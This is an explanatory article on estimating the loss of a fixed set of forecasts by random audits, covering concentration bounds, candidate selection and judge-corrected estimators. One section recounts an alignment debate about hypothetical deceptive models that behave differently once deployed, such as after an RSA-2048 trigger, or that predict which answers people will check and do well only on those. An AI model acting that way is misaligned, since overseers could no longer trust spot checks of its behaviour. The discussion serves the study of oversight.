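# Assessing a fixed set of predictions under distribution shift, compared with learning a predictor that generalises

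## The two tasks and the terms needed to compare them

A predictive model uses an input, such as a chest X-ray or a question, to predict an outcome that its user does not yet know. Developers normally test a model on the same kind of cases it learned from. The cases it is later used on often differ, for example because a hospital sees different kinds of patients or the economy has changed. Statisticians call this change *distribution shift*. When it happens, a good score on the old cases is weak evidence of how well the model will predict the new ones.

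One task is to measure how good the predictions are that the model has already made on the new cases. The other is to learn a model that predicts well on whichever cases of the new kind turn up. The two tasks share most of their notation, so it is easy to apply a result about one to the other by mistake.

### The running example

Suppose a firm trains a model on several years of yes/no questions with known answers. In December it gives the model 10,000 questions about the coming year, such as "Will the central bank cut its rate in March?" It saves the model's probability for each question and doesn't change any of them afterwards.

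Researchers have done something close to this. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 10,000 past yes/no questions from Polymarket, an online prediction market, and tested it on 1,265 later ones. Every forecast date in the test fell after the last training question had resolved.

Scoring a forecast requires a *loss*, a number that measures how bad the prediction was once the outcome is known. Write p for the forecast probability and y for the outcome, with y = 1 if the event happened and y = 0 if it did not. The Brier loss, which Turtel and colleagues used, is (p − y)². For a forecast of 0.8, the loss is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. For a forecast of 0.5, it is 0.25 either way. On their test questions, the most accurate model, an ensemble of seven runs, had an average loss of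 0.190, compared with 0.151 for the market's prices. Other losses suit other kinds of prediction, such as the zero–one loss for yes-or-no answers, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

*Assessment* starts from a fixed set: N inputs with the predictions p₁, p₂, … already made on them. It asks for the average loss on the set,

L = (1/N) Σ ℓ(pᵢ, yᵢ),

where ℓ is the loss and the sum runs over all N cases. In the example N is 10,000 and ℓ is the Brier loss. An answer consists of an estimate of L and some bound on how far off the estimate may be. How the model would do on question 10,001 does not come into it.

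*Learning* asks for a function f that returns a prediction for any input, including questions that nobody has written yet. The aim is a low *risk*,

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

the expected loss on a fresh case (X, Y) from the distribution of cases on which people will use f. "Low" usually means close to the lowest risk that any predictor in some stated class attains. An assessor who correctly reports that the 10,000 forecasts average a dreadful 0.31 has done the job. A learner who ends up with a predictor that bad has not.

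### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

The average loss on the set, L, is the mean of 10,000 numbers. It is determined as soon as the year is over, and its definition involves no distribution. Survey statisticians call this a finite-population mean. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) give the example of households whose poverty status an agency can find out only by a costly survey. The households and their poverty status are fixed, and the only randomness is in which households the agency visits. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) treats its evaluation data in the same way, with the choice of items to label as the only source of randomness. L is the same kind of mean, with the loss of each forecast in place of the poverty status of each household.

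The risk of one fitted predictor depends on questions that the firm might have asked but did not, so it stays uncertain even when every outcome is known. Turtel and colleagues' score of 0.190 on 1,265 questions had a 95% interval from 0.178 to 0.203, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.23 for the loss on a single question. With 10,000 independent questions of the same sort, the interval for the risk would still extend about 0.0045 to either side, whereas L would be known exactly. Real questions are not fully independent, since one election can settle dozens of them, so the uncertainty about the risk is larger.

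Wu and colleagues write the error in an estimate of the population mean as the sum of two parts. The first is the gap between the estimate and the mean of the fixed set, which arises because only some of the set's outcomes are observed. The second is the gap between the mean of the fixed set and the population mean, which arises because the set is itself a sample. Labelling more of the set shrinks the first part towards zero but does not change the second.

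In NIST's *New Report* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology draws the same line for tests of language models. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the questions in the test, and *generalized accuracy* is performance across the larger population of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. (Benchmark accuracy carries some uncertainty of its own, because a language model may answer the same question differently on a second run. The filed forecasts have no second run.)

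Most people who run benchmarks want the generalized figure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a teaching chapter on AI evaluation, remarks that we almost never care about the particular items in a benchmark. The firm in the example is an exception. If it has sold those 10,000 forecasts to clients, it is responsible for those particular forecasts.

The third quantity belongs to the training procedure. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, separate the question of how well a particular fitted model performs from the question of how well the algorithm that produced it performs. Write A for the algorithm and f̂ for the model that it returns from n training cases. The model's risk R(f̂) depends on which training cases happened to turn up and, for many algorithms, on a random seed. The expected risk of the procedure averages over both:

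R(A) = E[R(f̂)].

Labelled cases from the relevant distribution that were not used in training are enough to estimate R(f̂), but R(f̂) is only one of the values that R(A) averages.

A training procedure's expected risk can differ greatly from the risk of a particular model it produces. Turtel and colleagues found that one standard reinforcement-learning update could make their model become extremely overconfident, produce gibberish or collapse outright. Suppose a hypothetical procedure yields a model with risk 0.19 four times in five and a broken one with risk 0.50 the fifth time. Its expected risk is about 0.25, no better than answering 50% to everything, but a firm that holds one of the good models has a risk of only 0.19.

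### Source, target and kinds of shift

The *source distribution* is the distribution that the labelled training or calibration data came from. The *target distribution* is the distribution of the cases on which the predictions are made or will be used. In the example, past questions with known answers come from the source and next year's questions come from the target. The two may differ even when no time has passed. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that forecasting platforms lean towards topics that competitive forecasters find interesting, so a model that learned from such a platform faces a different mix of topics when a ministry sends in its own list of questions.

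Writers on the subject sort shifts by which part of the joint distribution of input x and outcome y stays put.

- *Covariate shift*: the distribution of inputs changes, and the distribution of the outcome given the input does not. Next year's list has more election questions and fewer about sport, but a question with given wording and given news behind it resolves yes as often as before.
- *Label shift*: the frequency of outcomes changes, and the distribution of inputs given the outcome does not. Past questions resolved yes 40% of the time and next year's do so 25% of the time, but the yes questions, taken as a group, look like yes questions always did.
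- *Conditional shift*: the distribution of the outcome given the input changes. A new governor stops cutting rates after weak employment figures, so the same question with the same headlines now resolves yes less often.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, explain label shift with a pneumonia detector. In the training data 0.1% of patients have the disease, and one January the detector flags 5%. They suggest that during an outbreak, more people may have pneumonia while it looks the same on an X-ray. The chance of pneumonia given a cough then rises too, and a model that assumes covariate shift would not account for this rise.

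Label shift therefore nearly always changes the distribution of the outcome given the input as well. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the odds of yes for every question by the same factor, the new base-rate odds divided by the old, so a single number describes the whole change. With the figures above, the factor is (0.25/0.75) ÷ (0.40/0.60), or one half. A question that used to deserve a probability of 60% had odds of 1.5. Its odds are now 0.75, a probability of about 43%. No such number describes the change in the new governor example, and "conditional shift" without further comment means this unstructured case. *Shift Happens* (2021) lists part of it under the name *concept shift* and calls it hard to adapt to in general, because the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed in an unknown way.

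Label shift is also called prior probability shift, target shift and global drift, according to *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023). The categories of shift can overlap, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes. If a question's wording fully determined its answer, a change in the share of questions whose answer is yes could leave both conditional distributions unchanged, and would then count as both covariate shift and label shift.

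An analyst who has labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs may be unable to tell which shift has happened. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) construct a case where the same data fit both covariate shift and label shift, but the classifier's error depends on which one occurred. The analyst has to use knowledge of the subject to decide which shift to assume. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that shifts in the inputs dominate in image recognition, where people label a given picture consistently, and that conditional shifts are common in tables of social and economic data, where variables that matter are missing. Forecasting questions are probably more like the tables, because a question and a few headlines leave out most of what decides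 the outcome.

### What a guarantee promises

A *finite-sample guarantee* is a statement that, with n observations, the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ for every distribution that the assumptions allow. An *asymptotic guarantee* describes the limit as n goes to infinity, and the theorem alone doesn't establish how well that limit approximates the behaviour at, say, n = 400.

Lipton and colleagues prove both an asymptotic and a finite-sample result for an estimator of the ratio of each outcome's frequency in the target to its frequency in the source. Asymptotically, the estimates converge to the true ratios as the source and target samples grow. The finite-sample result bounds the squared error with a stated probability, provided that n, the number of labelled source cases, exceeds 80 log(n)/σ², where σ measures how well the classifier separates the outcomes. A classifier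 that is right 70% of the time on each of two equally common outcomes has σ = 0.2, so the bound applies only with nearly 20,000 labelled cases or more, which may be more than are available.

Asymptotic intervals err in the other direction, containing the true value less often than they should. The usual 95% interval for an accuracy relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations are approximately normal. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tens of thousands of small tests with known true accuracies. At 100 questions per test, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model answers all of 20 questions correctly, the interval shrinks to a single point, even though the true accuracy is still uncertain.

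Many methods combine finite-sample and asymptotic guarantees. For example, the estimator of Wu and colleagues is unbiased at every n, but its confidence interval is valid only in the limit of large n. They added a correction because the uncorrected intervals were sometimes too narrow when few labels were available.

The probability 1 − δ also refers to different sources of randomness in the two tasks. When an assessor picks forecasts at random to check, the probability is over that selection, which the assessor controls. For a learner, it is over the draw of training questions from the world, so the guarantee depends on assumptions about how those questions arise.

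Guarantees for learning require a measure of how rich the class of candidate predictors is, because the learner picks a predictor after seeing the data, and a rich class always contains some that fit by luck. The standard measure for yes/no classifiers is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the rules "answer yes if the market price is above t", one for each threshold t, have VC dimension 1. They can label any single question either way, but given two questions priced at 0.3 and 0.7, no threshold yields yes on the first and no on the second. Straight lines in a plane have VC dimension 3, because they can split three suitably placed points in every possible way but can never do so with four.

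Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, recalls a classical result that relates the VC dimension d of a class to the sample size needed to tell its rules apart. If the sample size is of order (d ln(1/α) + ln(1/δ))/α, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every two rules in the class that disagree on more than a fraction α of all cases also disagree somewhere in the sample. This sample size grows linearly with d.

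Some other guarantees rely on *exchangeability*. Cases are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed list, although those are not independent. If we shuffle the 10,000 forecasts, the first 500 are exchangeable with the other 9,500. Last year's questions are generally not exchangeable with next year's, because the order of the years carries information.

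### What an assessor or a learner may have to work with

The direct way to measure performance on new cases is to obtain their true outcomes. Garg and colleagues regard this as too slow and expensive in many deployments, and they study how well performance can be estimated from labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs alone. Wu and colleagues take a middle position and use a limited budget to obtain the outcomes of some cases.

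In forecasting, the outcomes eventually become known. Paleka and colleagues describe asking a forecaster unresolved questions and waiting for the outcomes as the gold standard. But the questions that resolve first are an unrepresentative sample, because a question about whether something will happen before December can resolve early as yes but usually can't resolve as no until the deadline.

| Available | In the forecasting example | Still missing |
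|---|---|---|
| Labels for some of the set | Staff look up the outcomes of a few hundred of the 10,000 questions after the year ends | The outcomes of the rest |
| Unlabelled target inputs only | The text of next year's questions | Any outcome, past or future |
| Labelled source data | Past questions with their answers | Any information about how next year differs |
| Outcomes that arrive later | Questions resolve one after another during the year | The outcomes at the time when the forecasts are needed |

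## Checking a fixed set by labelling a random sample of it

When the year is over, the firm in the running example could find L exactly by looking up all 10,000 outcomes. It could instead look up the outcomes of a few hundred forecasts chosen at random and use their average loss as an estimate of L. The possible error of this estimate depends mainly on how many outcomes the firm looks up, and not on the model, the data the model learned from, or how next year differs from the past.

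### The bound

The firm must save its N predictions before any are sampled. A computer then draws n of them, giving every prediction the same chance at each draw. For now, we assume that it draws with replacement, so the same prediction can come up twice. These n predictions are the *audit sample*. Staff find out their true outcomes and calculate the sample's average loss, L̂.

The Brier loss and the zero–one loss both lie between 0 and 1. For any loss with that range, *Hoeffding's inequality*, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits the chance of a large error:

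P(|L̂ − L| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t turns this into an error bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|L̂ − L| ≤ √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. With 400 labels the bound is √(3.69/800), or about 0.068. If the 400 forecasts in the sample have an average loss of 0.21, the firm can conclude that L lies between 0.142 and 0.278. Answering 50% to every question would score 0.25, which is inside this interval, so the sample doesn't show whether the forecasts do better than that. Halving the bound takes four times as many labels. A half-width of 0.03 takes about 2,050 labels, and if the average loss were still 0.21, the interval from 0.18 to 0.24 would show that the forecasts beat a constant 50%.

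Hoeffding's bound holds at any sample size, but it is wide because it uses only the range of the losses. With a standard deviation of 0.23, as in Turtel and colleagues' results, the usual normal approximation gives a half-width of about 0.023 from 400 labels, a third of Hoeffding's. However, the approximation is guaranteed only asymptotically.

A loss with a wider range has a proportionally wider bound. The logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, has no upper limit, so the inequality does not apply to it directly. If the firm never forecasts below 1% or above 99%, the loss has a range of about 4.6, and the bound from 400 labels is about 0.31.

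### Why the model's complexity drops out

The proof is short. Let Zⱼ be the loss of the jth forecast drawn, minus L. Every member of the set has the same chance of selection, so the expected value of Zⱼ is exactly zero. For any λ > 0, Markov's inequality gives

P(L̂ − L ≥ t) ≤ exp(−λnt) · E[exp(λ(Z₁ + … + Zₙ))].

The draws are independent, so the expectation on the right is a product of n separate expectations. Hoeffding showed that a variable Z with mean zero and values in an interval of length 1 satisfies E[exp(λZ)] ≤ exp(λ²/8). The right-hand side is therefore at most exp(nλ²/8 − λnt), which is smallest at λ = 4t, where it equals exp(−2nt²). The same argument applies to errors in the other direction, and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2.

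This proof uses the model only through its list of N losses, so it applies to a neural network with a trillion parameters as well as to predictions made by tossing a coin. The model's complexity is irrelevant because each Zⱼ has mean zero for any model. This holds because the list was complete before the computer drew the sample, so the losses are constants and the draw is the only source of randomness.

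Suppose instead that the developers see the 400 outcomes first. They could build a model that memorises those answers and gives 50% for everything else. Its average loss on the audit sample is 0, but L is 0.24. The losses now depend on which forecasts were drawn, so the expected value of Zⱼ is no longer zero and the proof fails at that step. Machine-learning courses teach students to avoid this mistake by never training on test data, which *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* describes as perhaps the most important rule in the field.

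The proof doesn't depend on distribution shift, for the same reason that it doesn't depend on complexity. It makes no use of the past questions. If a new central bank governor has made the firm's interest-rate forecasts useless, those forecasts have high losses in the list, and they appear in the audit sample roughly in proportion to their number. The audit doesn't show why they were bad, but estimating L doesn't require knowing that.

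The outcomes need not be independent of each other either. Dependence between them adds uncertainty about the risk but not about L. Any set of outcomes gives a list of 10,000 losses, and the inequality holds for every such list, provided that the sample was drawn independently of the outcomes.

Sampling at random from a fixed set is a weaker requirement than the usual one for a test set. Talwar describes testing on fresh, independent draws from the distribution of interest as mathematically sound, but such draws are hard to obtain in practice. An assessor with a fixed set already has the whole population, so they can sample it with a random number generator.

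### Sampling without replacement

Real audits sample without replacement, because looking up the same outcome twice adds no information. Hoeffding's bound still holds, but it is wider than necessary when the sample is a large part of the set. If all 10,000 outcomes were looked up, L would be known exactly, but the bound would still allow an error of 0.0136.

Serfling (1974) proved sharper bounds that take account of the sampling fraction n/N. For losses between 0 and 1, his result leads to

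|L̂ − L| ≤ √((1 − (n − 1)/N) · ln(2/δ) / (2n))

with probability at least 1 − δ. The new factor is close to 1 when the sample is a small part of the set and close to 0 when it is nearly all of it. For the firm's 10,000 forecasts, the half-widths at 95% confidence are:

| Labels (n) | Hoeffding | Serfling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1358 | 0.1351 |
| 400 | 0.0679 | 0.0665 |
| 2,050 | 0.0300 | 0.0267 |
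| 5,000 | 0.0192 | 0.0136 |
| 9,000 | 0.0143 | 0.0045 |
| 10,000 | 0.0136 | 0.0001 |

Serfling's factor reduces the number of labels needed for a half-width of 0.03 from 2,050 to about 1,700. The correction matters more for small sets. If the firm had made only 500 forecasts, 400 labels would give a half-width of about 0.031. For a set of ten million, 400 labels would give 0.068, almost the same as for 10,000, so auditing a very large set takes hardly more labels than auditing a fairly large one.

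The last row of the table should be zero, as Serfling knew. *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement* (2013) reports that he remarked that 1 − n/N would be the more natural factor but never published a result with it. The paper gives a bound with this factor, which slightly improves on Serfling's when the sample is more than half of the set.

The deviations of all N losses from their mean L add up to zero, so the sum of the deviations in the sample and the sum in the unlabelled remainder are equal in size and opposite in sign. When the remainder is smaller than the sample, it is better to apply Serfling's result to the remainder. This replaces his factor with (1 − n/N)(1 + 1/n), which is zero when n = N. With 9,000 labels the two factors agree to about one part in a thousand, so the gain is noticeable only for the last few labels.

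These bounds limit the size of the error but don't show how often an audit overestimates or underestimates the loss. Suppose one of the 10,000 forecasts has a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0, so L is 0.0001. An audit of 400 misses the bad forecast 96% of the time and estimates L as 0. The other 4% of the time, it estimates L as 0.0025. The estimate is right on average but nearly always too low. In *Concentration inequalities for the sum in sampling without replacement*, Ai, Kuželka and Pelekis (2025) derive lower and upper bounds on the probability that a sample's sum exceeds its expected value. For an audit, this is the probability of overestimating the loss by any amount.

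### Choosing the best of many candidates

A firm often wants to use its audit to choose between several models. Suppose it has K = 1,000 candidates, each with saved predictions on the same 10,000 questions. The firm draws one random audit sample of 400 questions and picks the candidate with the lowest average loss on it.

The bound of 0.068 does not apply to the winner, because the firm used the sample to choose it. For example, if 1,000 candidates answered yes/no questions by tossing coins, each would be wrong on about half of the set. On a sample of 400, their error rates would scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, and the lowest would typically be about 42%, even though that candidate is no better than the rest.

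The remedy is a *union bound*. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. For any one candidate, the chance of an error of t or more is at most 2 exp(−2nt²), so the chance that this happens to any of the K candidates is at most 2K exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ gives

√(ln(2K/δ) / (2n)),

which for 1,000 candidates and 400 labels is about 0.115. With probability at least 95%, all 1,000 estimates are within 0.115 of the true values at once, and so the winner's estimate is too. The winner's true average loss is also at most 0.23 above that of the best candidate, because the audit may flatter the winner by 0.115 and wrong the best candidate by as much.

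The number of labels needed for a given half-width grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidates, getting back to 0.068 takes about 1,150 labels instead of 400. With a million candidates and 400 labels, the half-width would be about 0.148. Alternatively, the firm can choose the winner with one audit sample and assess it with a second, independent sample of 400. The winner's predictions don't depend on the second sample, so the half-width is again 0.068.

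The union bound applies only if the 1,000 lists of predictions exist before the sample is drawn. If developers look at the results and then build a new candidate, they may arrive at any list of predictions, so the bound has to cover every possible list. For 10,000 yes/no questions, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ such lists. With K that large and 400 labels, the formula gives an error of about 2.9, which is useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1. Guarantees for learning therefore need a limit on the richness of the class of predictors.

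### The argument about random checks in AI alignment

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, reached the same result in a different way. Paul Christiano's *Learning the prior* (2020) starts with a dataset D of past cases with known answers and a new set D\* of questions that someone needs answered. In his example, D holds forecasts from the last few years, and D\* holds questions about the coming years that matter for planning.

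The standard approach is to fit a model to D and apply it to D\*. Christiano objects that many models fit D about equally well, and that the details of the training method determine which one it produces, perhaps the one with the smallest weights or the one the optimiser finds most easily. The forecasts for D\* therefore depend on these details, and Christiano sees no reason for them to match what a thoughtful person would believe after studying D. He considers this a safety problem as well as a waste of data.

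His alternative is easiest to follow when D is small enough for people to read. People study D and then write forecasts for many randomly chosen members of D\*. A model learns to imitate these forecasts and predicts the rest. People apply what they learned from D to the new questions in D\*, so the model only has to generalise from a random sample of D\* to the rest of the same set.

When D is too large to read, Christiano proposes to search for a few pages of background material, Z, that a person can take as given when forecasting. Z might contain rules for extrapolating trends or estimates of important quantities. The search looks for the Z that maximises

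log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z),

where Prior(Z) is how plausible people find the material and the sum measures how well people who accept it would predict the known answers in D. People then use the winning Z to forecast random members of D\*, as before. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* illustrates the scheme with the labelling of dog breeds, and notes that nobody would need it for dogs, because labellers could simply use a guide to the breeds. The scheme is for cases in which no such guide exists and people cannot learn the lessons of D by reading it.

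A commenter, ESRogs, asked whether this only moves the problem, since the model that imitates people also has its own training quirks. Christiano answered that one can draw as many random samples from D\* as one likes, and that neural networks do well when the cases they meet come from the distribution they were trained on. Another commenter, wangscarpet, pointed out that two network designs trained on the same human forecasts would still give slightly different answers on the rest. Both are right. The model's design still affects its answers, but a second random sample of human forecasts, kept out of training, would reveal how far those answers are from people's on average. (They could still be far off on a few questions too rare to turn up in the sample, as Daniel Kokotajlo objected and Christiano conceded.)

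Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, soon replied that Christiano had misidentified the benefit. Christiano had stressed that the cases used in training and the cases encountered in use would come from the same distribution. Hubinger doubted that the distributions are ever quite the same, because a deceptive model might treat the cases where people rely on it differently from its training cases. Christiano had earlier given an example involving RSA-2048, a published number that nobody has factored. A model could behave well until someone factors the number and badly afterwards, and no training data from before then would reveal this.

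Hubinger valued the scheme because people could check any of the model's answers by working out what a person with access to Z would have said. If they choose answers to check at random, those answers are a representative sample of the model's behaviour on the new questions. He called this property *verifiability*. It provides a guarantee about average behaviour even when the training data came from a different distribution.

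Rohin Shah objected that this was ordinary validation, since practitioners always test a model on labelled cases kept out of training. As he saw it, Hubinger was randomly splitting the new questions into some to check and some to rely on, then applying the standard theorem for independent draws from one distribution. He agreed that the theorem holds whatever the training data were.

Shah is right about the Hoeffding bound above, but overlooks where practitioners usually get their validation cases. If the firm sets aside 400 randomly chosen past questions and tests the model on them, the half-width of 0.068 applies to past questions. Labelling 400 randomly chosen questions from next year's list gives the same half-width for the forecasts it sold. The firm already has the answers to the past questions, but it has to wait for next year's outcomes.

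The two eventually agreed that the guarantee holds only if the validation cases come from the same distribution as the cases where people will rely on the predictions. The training cases need not, but it helps if they do, because a model usually predicts best on cases like those it learned from. Shah described this as a division between safety, which depends on the match between validation and use, and capability, which depends on the match between training and validation. An audit of forecasts from a badly trained model would be as precise as an audit of good ones, but the measured loss would be high.

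Factoring RSA-2048 later can't change a fixed set of forecasts. If someone had already factored the number when the model made its forecasts, the bad ones are in the list and the audit samples them like any others. But if a model keeps answering questions, an audit of this year's answers gives no guarantee for next year's, so people would have to keep checking random samples of its answers for as long as they rely on it.

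### What an audit has to assume

The firm will look up only 400 outcomes, but it doesn't know in advance which 400, so it needs to be able to label any forecast in the set. Hubinger called the equivalent requirement in his setting a tall order, because people would need some way to check the answer to every question they wanted to use the model for.

If a few outcomes can't be obtained, the firm can still compute a wider interval. Suppose it finds 360 of the 400 outcomes, with an average loss of 0.20. Counting the 40 missing losses first as 0 and then as 1 gives estimates of 0.18 and 0.28. After allowing for the error bound, L lies between about 0.11 and 0.35. Replacing the 40 with questions that are easier to settle would narrow the interval but lose the guarantee, because those questions may also be easier to forecast.

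The labels must also be correct. If the labeller is wrong about a share e of the set, the average loss computed from those labels can differ from L by as much as e, and collecting more labels of the same quality does not reduce this error. If a model gets 10% of yes/no questions wrong and the labeller independently gets 5% wrong, the audit will show an error rate of about 14%. Shared mistakes make the measured error rate too low. For example, if the labeller and the model both trust the same faulty news report, the audit counts a wrong forecast as right.

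Christiano's scheme has a stronger form of this issue because its labels are human forecasts. These are available before the year begins, but an audit against them measures how closely the model agrees with people. If the human forecasts have a Brier loss of 0.19 and their mean squared difference from the model's forecasts is 0.01, the model's Brier loss could be anywhere from about 0.11 to 0.29, and only the actual outcomes would narrow that range.

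Hubinger suggested going further and accepting an answer once the model has given a justification that convinces a person. Shah replied that this assumes people are convinced only of what is true. Hubinger agreed, and noted that *debate*, a method in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, relies on a similar assumption. Hoeffding's inequality cannot help if the labeller is convinced of something false, because using it this way assumes the labels are correct.

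Finally, the selection must be random. Suppose 30% of the firm's questions are easy to look up and have an average loss of 0.10, while the rest average 0.25. L is then 0.205, but staff who check only the easy ones will report about 0.10, however many they check. The firm can give some forecasts a higher chance of selection than others, as long as it knows the chances it used and weights the losses accordingly.

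Shah and Hubinger agreed that checking a sample of answers fails if the model can predict which ones people will check, since it could answer those well and the others badly. Shah mentioned a model that predicts the output of a pseudorandom number generator, and Hubinger thought that genuine randomness would not be hard to obtain. With a fixed set, a simple precaution is to generate the random numbers only after the predictions have been recorded.

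## Getting a tighter estimate from few labels

A plain audit of 300 forecasts ignores the other 9,700, although the firm can often learn something about them cheaply. Once the year is over, it could have a language model search the news and decide how each of the 10,000 questions turned out. Some of these decisions would be wrong, so the firm can't treat them all as true. But if staff also establish 300 outcomes themselves, combining the two sources usually gives a more precise estimate of L than the 300 outcomes alone, without bias from the model's mistakes.

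A *judge* is a model that grades predictions or answers. Its grades are a *proxy* for the true labels, a substitute that is easier to obtain but may be wrong.

### Correcting the judge

Write ℓᵢ for the true loss of forecast i, and gᵢ for the loss it would have if the judge were right about the outcome. The firm knows gᵢ for all N forecasts but ℓᵢ only for the n forecasts in the audit sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two as

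L̂ₚₚ = (1/N) Σ gᵢ + (1/n) Σ (ℓᵢ − gᵢ),

where the first sum runs over the whole set and the second over the audit sample. The first term is the judge's average, and the second is the average correction that staff had to make to it. Survey statisticians have long known this formula as the *difference estimator*. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the idea from means to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities.

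The estimate is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the judge is. Every forecast has the same chance of being in the audit sample, so the expected value of the second term is the mean correction over the whole set, which equals L minus the judge's average. Adding the judge's average gives L. A judge that answered at random would make the estimate noisier without biasing it.

The staff must take their sample from the fixed set. A judge that did well on last year's news may do worse on this year's, and corrections measured on last year's questions would not reveal that. The judge must also be final before anyone compares it with the audit labels. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns that even reading the disagreements and adjusting the judge's prompt counts as cheating. The adjusted judge fits the labelled items better than the rest, so the correction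 comes out too small.

Many researchers skip the correction if the judge agrees well with people on a small sample. They often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In Arawjo's simulations of comparisons with no real difference, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 could still produce a "significant" difference about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The corrected tests stayed close to 5%. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) also found that the method of Angelopoulos and colleagues gives valid intervals, while treating predictions as data gives them only under very strong assumptions.

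### When the correction helps

For a random sample without replacement, the variance of the plain estimate is

(1 − n/N) · S²(ℓ) / n,

where S²(ℓ) is the variance of the true losses over the set. The corrected estimate has the same formula with S²(ℓ − g), the variance of the corrections, in place of S²(ℓ). If ρ is the correlation between ℓ and g over the set, then

S²(ℓ − g) = S²(ℓ) + S²(g) − 2ρ S(ℓ) S(g).

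The correction therefore helps exactly when ρ exceeds S(g) / (2S(ℓ)). If the judge's losses vary about as much as the true ones, the correlation must exceed one half. A judge that is too harsh by the same amount on every forecast does no harm, because adding a constant to every loss doesn't change the variance.

Suppose the firm counts a forecast as wrong if it gave the higher probability to the outcome that didn't happen, and 30% of the 10,000 forecasts are wrong. The judge's verdicts are right for 90% of the 10,000. Misleading reports that cause errors in the forecasting model tend to cause errors in the judge too, so most of the judge's mistakes are wrong forecasts marked as correct. These make up 8% of the set, and correct forecasts marked as wrong make up 2%, so the judge's verdicts give an error rate of 30% − 8% + 2% = 24%.

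Staff now look up 300 outcomes, and by bad luck the sample contains rather many errors. They find 99 wrong forecasts, where the judge had rejected 81. The plain estimate is 99/300, or 33%. The corrected estimate is 24% + (99 − 81)/300 = 30%. The judge rejected 27% of the sample but only 24% of the whole set, so the sample was probably harder than average, and the formula takes off the difference. (It won't usually land exactly on the true value, as it does here.)

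The true losses have a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the standard error of the plain estimate is √(0.97 × 0.21/300), or 2.6 percentage points. The corrections are +1 for 8% of the set, −1 for 2% and 0 for the rest, which gives a variance of about 0.096 and a standard error of 1.8 points. A plain audit would need about 630 labels to be as precise.

A judge that agrees with the truth 90% of the time may not tighten the estimate. If 10% of the forecasts were wrong, and the judge's mistakes went equally often in each direction, the losses would have a variance of 0.09 and the corrections a variance of 0.10, so using the judge would make the estimate slightly worse. A judge that passed every forecast would also agree with the truth 90% of the time, but it would add no information.

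The usual remedy is to give the judge less weight. Multiplying every gᵢ by a constant b leaves the estimate unbiased, and the best choice, b = ρS(ℓ)/S(g), reduces the variance to 1 − ρ² times that of the plain estimate, so it can't be worse than ignoring the judge. In the first example the best b is about 0.81, and the standard error falls slightly further, to 1.7 points. The best b is unknown in practice, so PPI++, a later version of the method, estimates it from the labelled sample. This adds noise when labels are few and can introduce a small bias.

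Arawjo gives a formula for how many plain labels would be as good as n labels plus a judge:

n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)).

With the best b, ρ² is about 0.57 in the first example, and the formula gives about 670 labels. In the second example, where few forecasts are wrong, ρ² is about 0.20 and the formula gives about 370. Even with unlimited judged forecasts, the labels can be at most 1/(1 − ρ²) times as informative as they are alone, so a tenfold gain requires ρ² of at least 0.9.

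Arawjo checked this by simulating tests with 1,000 judged items and judges of varying quality. On average, the labels were worth about 1.6 times as many labels when ρ² was 0.4, and about 2.3 times as many when it was 0.6. When ρ² was 0.2, the average gain in the worst setting was only 6%, and Arawjo advises against using a judge with ρ² below 0.2.

### Stratified sampling

The firm can also use the judge's verdicts before it samples. In *stratified sampling*, an assessor divides the set into groups called *strata*, draws a random sample from each, and adds up the sample averages in proportion to the sizes of the strata:

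L̂ₛₜᵣ = Σ (Nₕ/N) × (average loss of the nₕ labelled items in stratum h).

Each stratum's sample average is unbiased for that stratum, so the total is unbiased for L however the assessor chooses the strata and divides the labels among them, as long as these choices are fixed before the labels are seen. Only differences within strata contribute to the error, because each stratum's share of the set is known exactly.

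In the example, the judge rejected 2,400 forecasts, of which 92% are wrong, and passed 7,600, of which 11% are wrong. A proportional stratified sample takes 72 of the rejected forecasts and 228 of the passed ones. Its standard error is 1.7 points, the same as for the correction with the best b. Adding the correction to the stratified sample would change nothing, because the judge gave every forecast within a stratum the same verdict.

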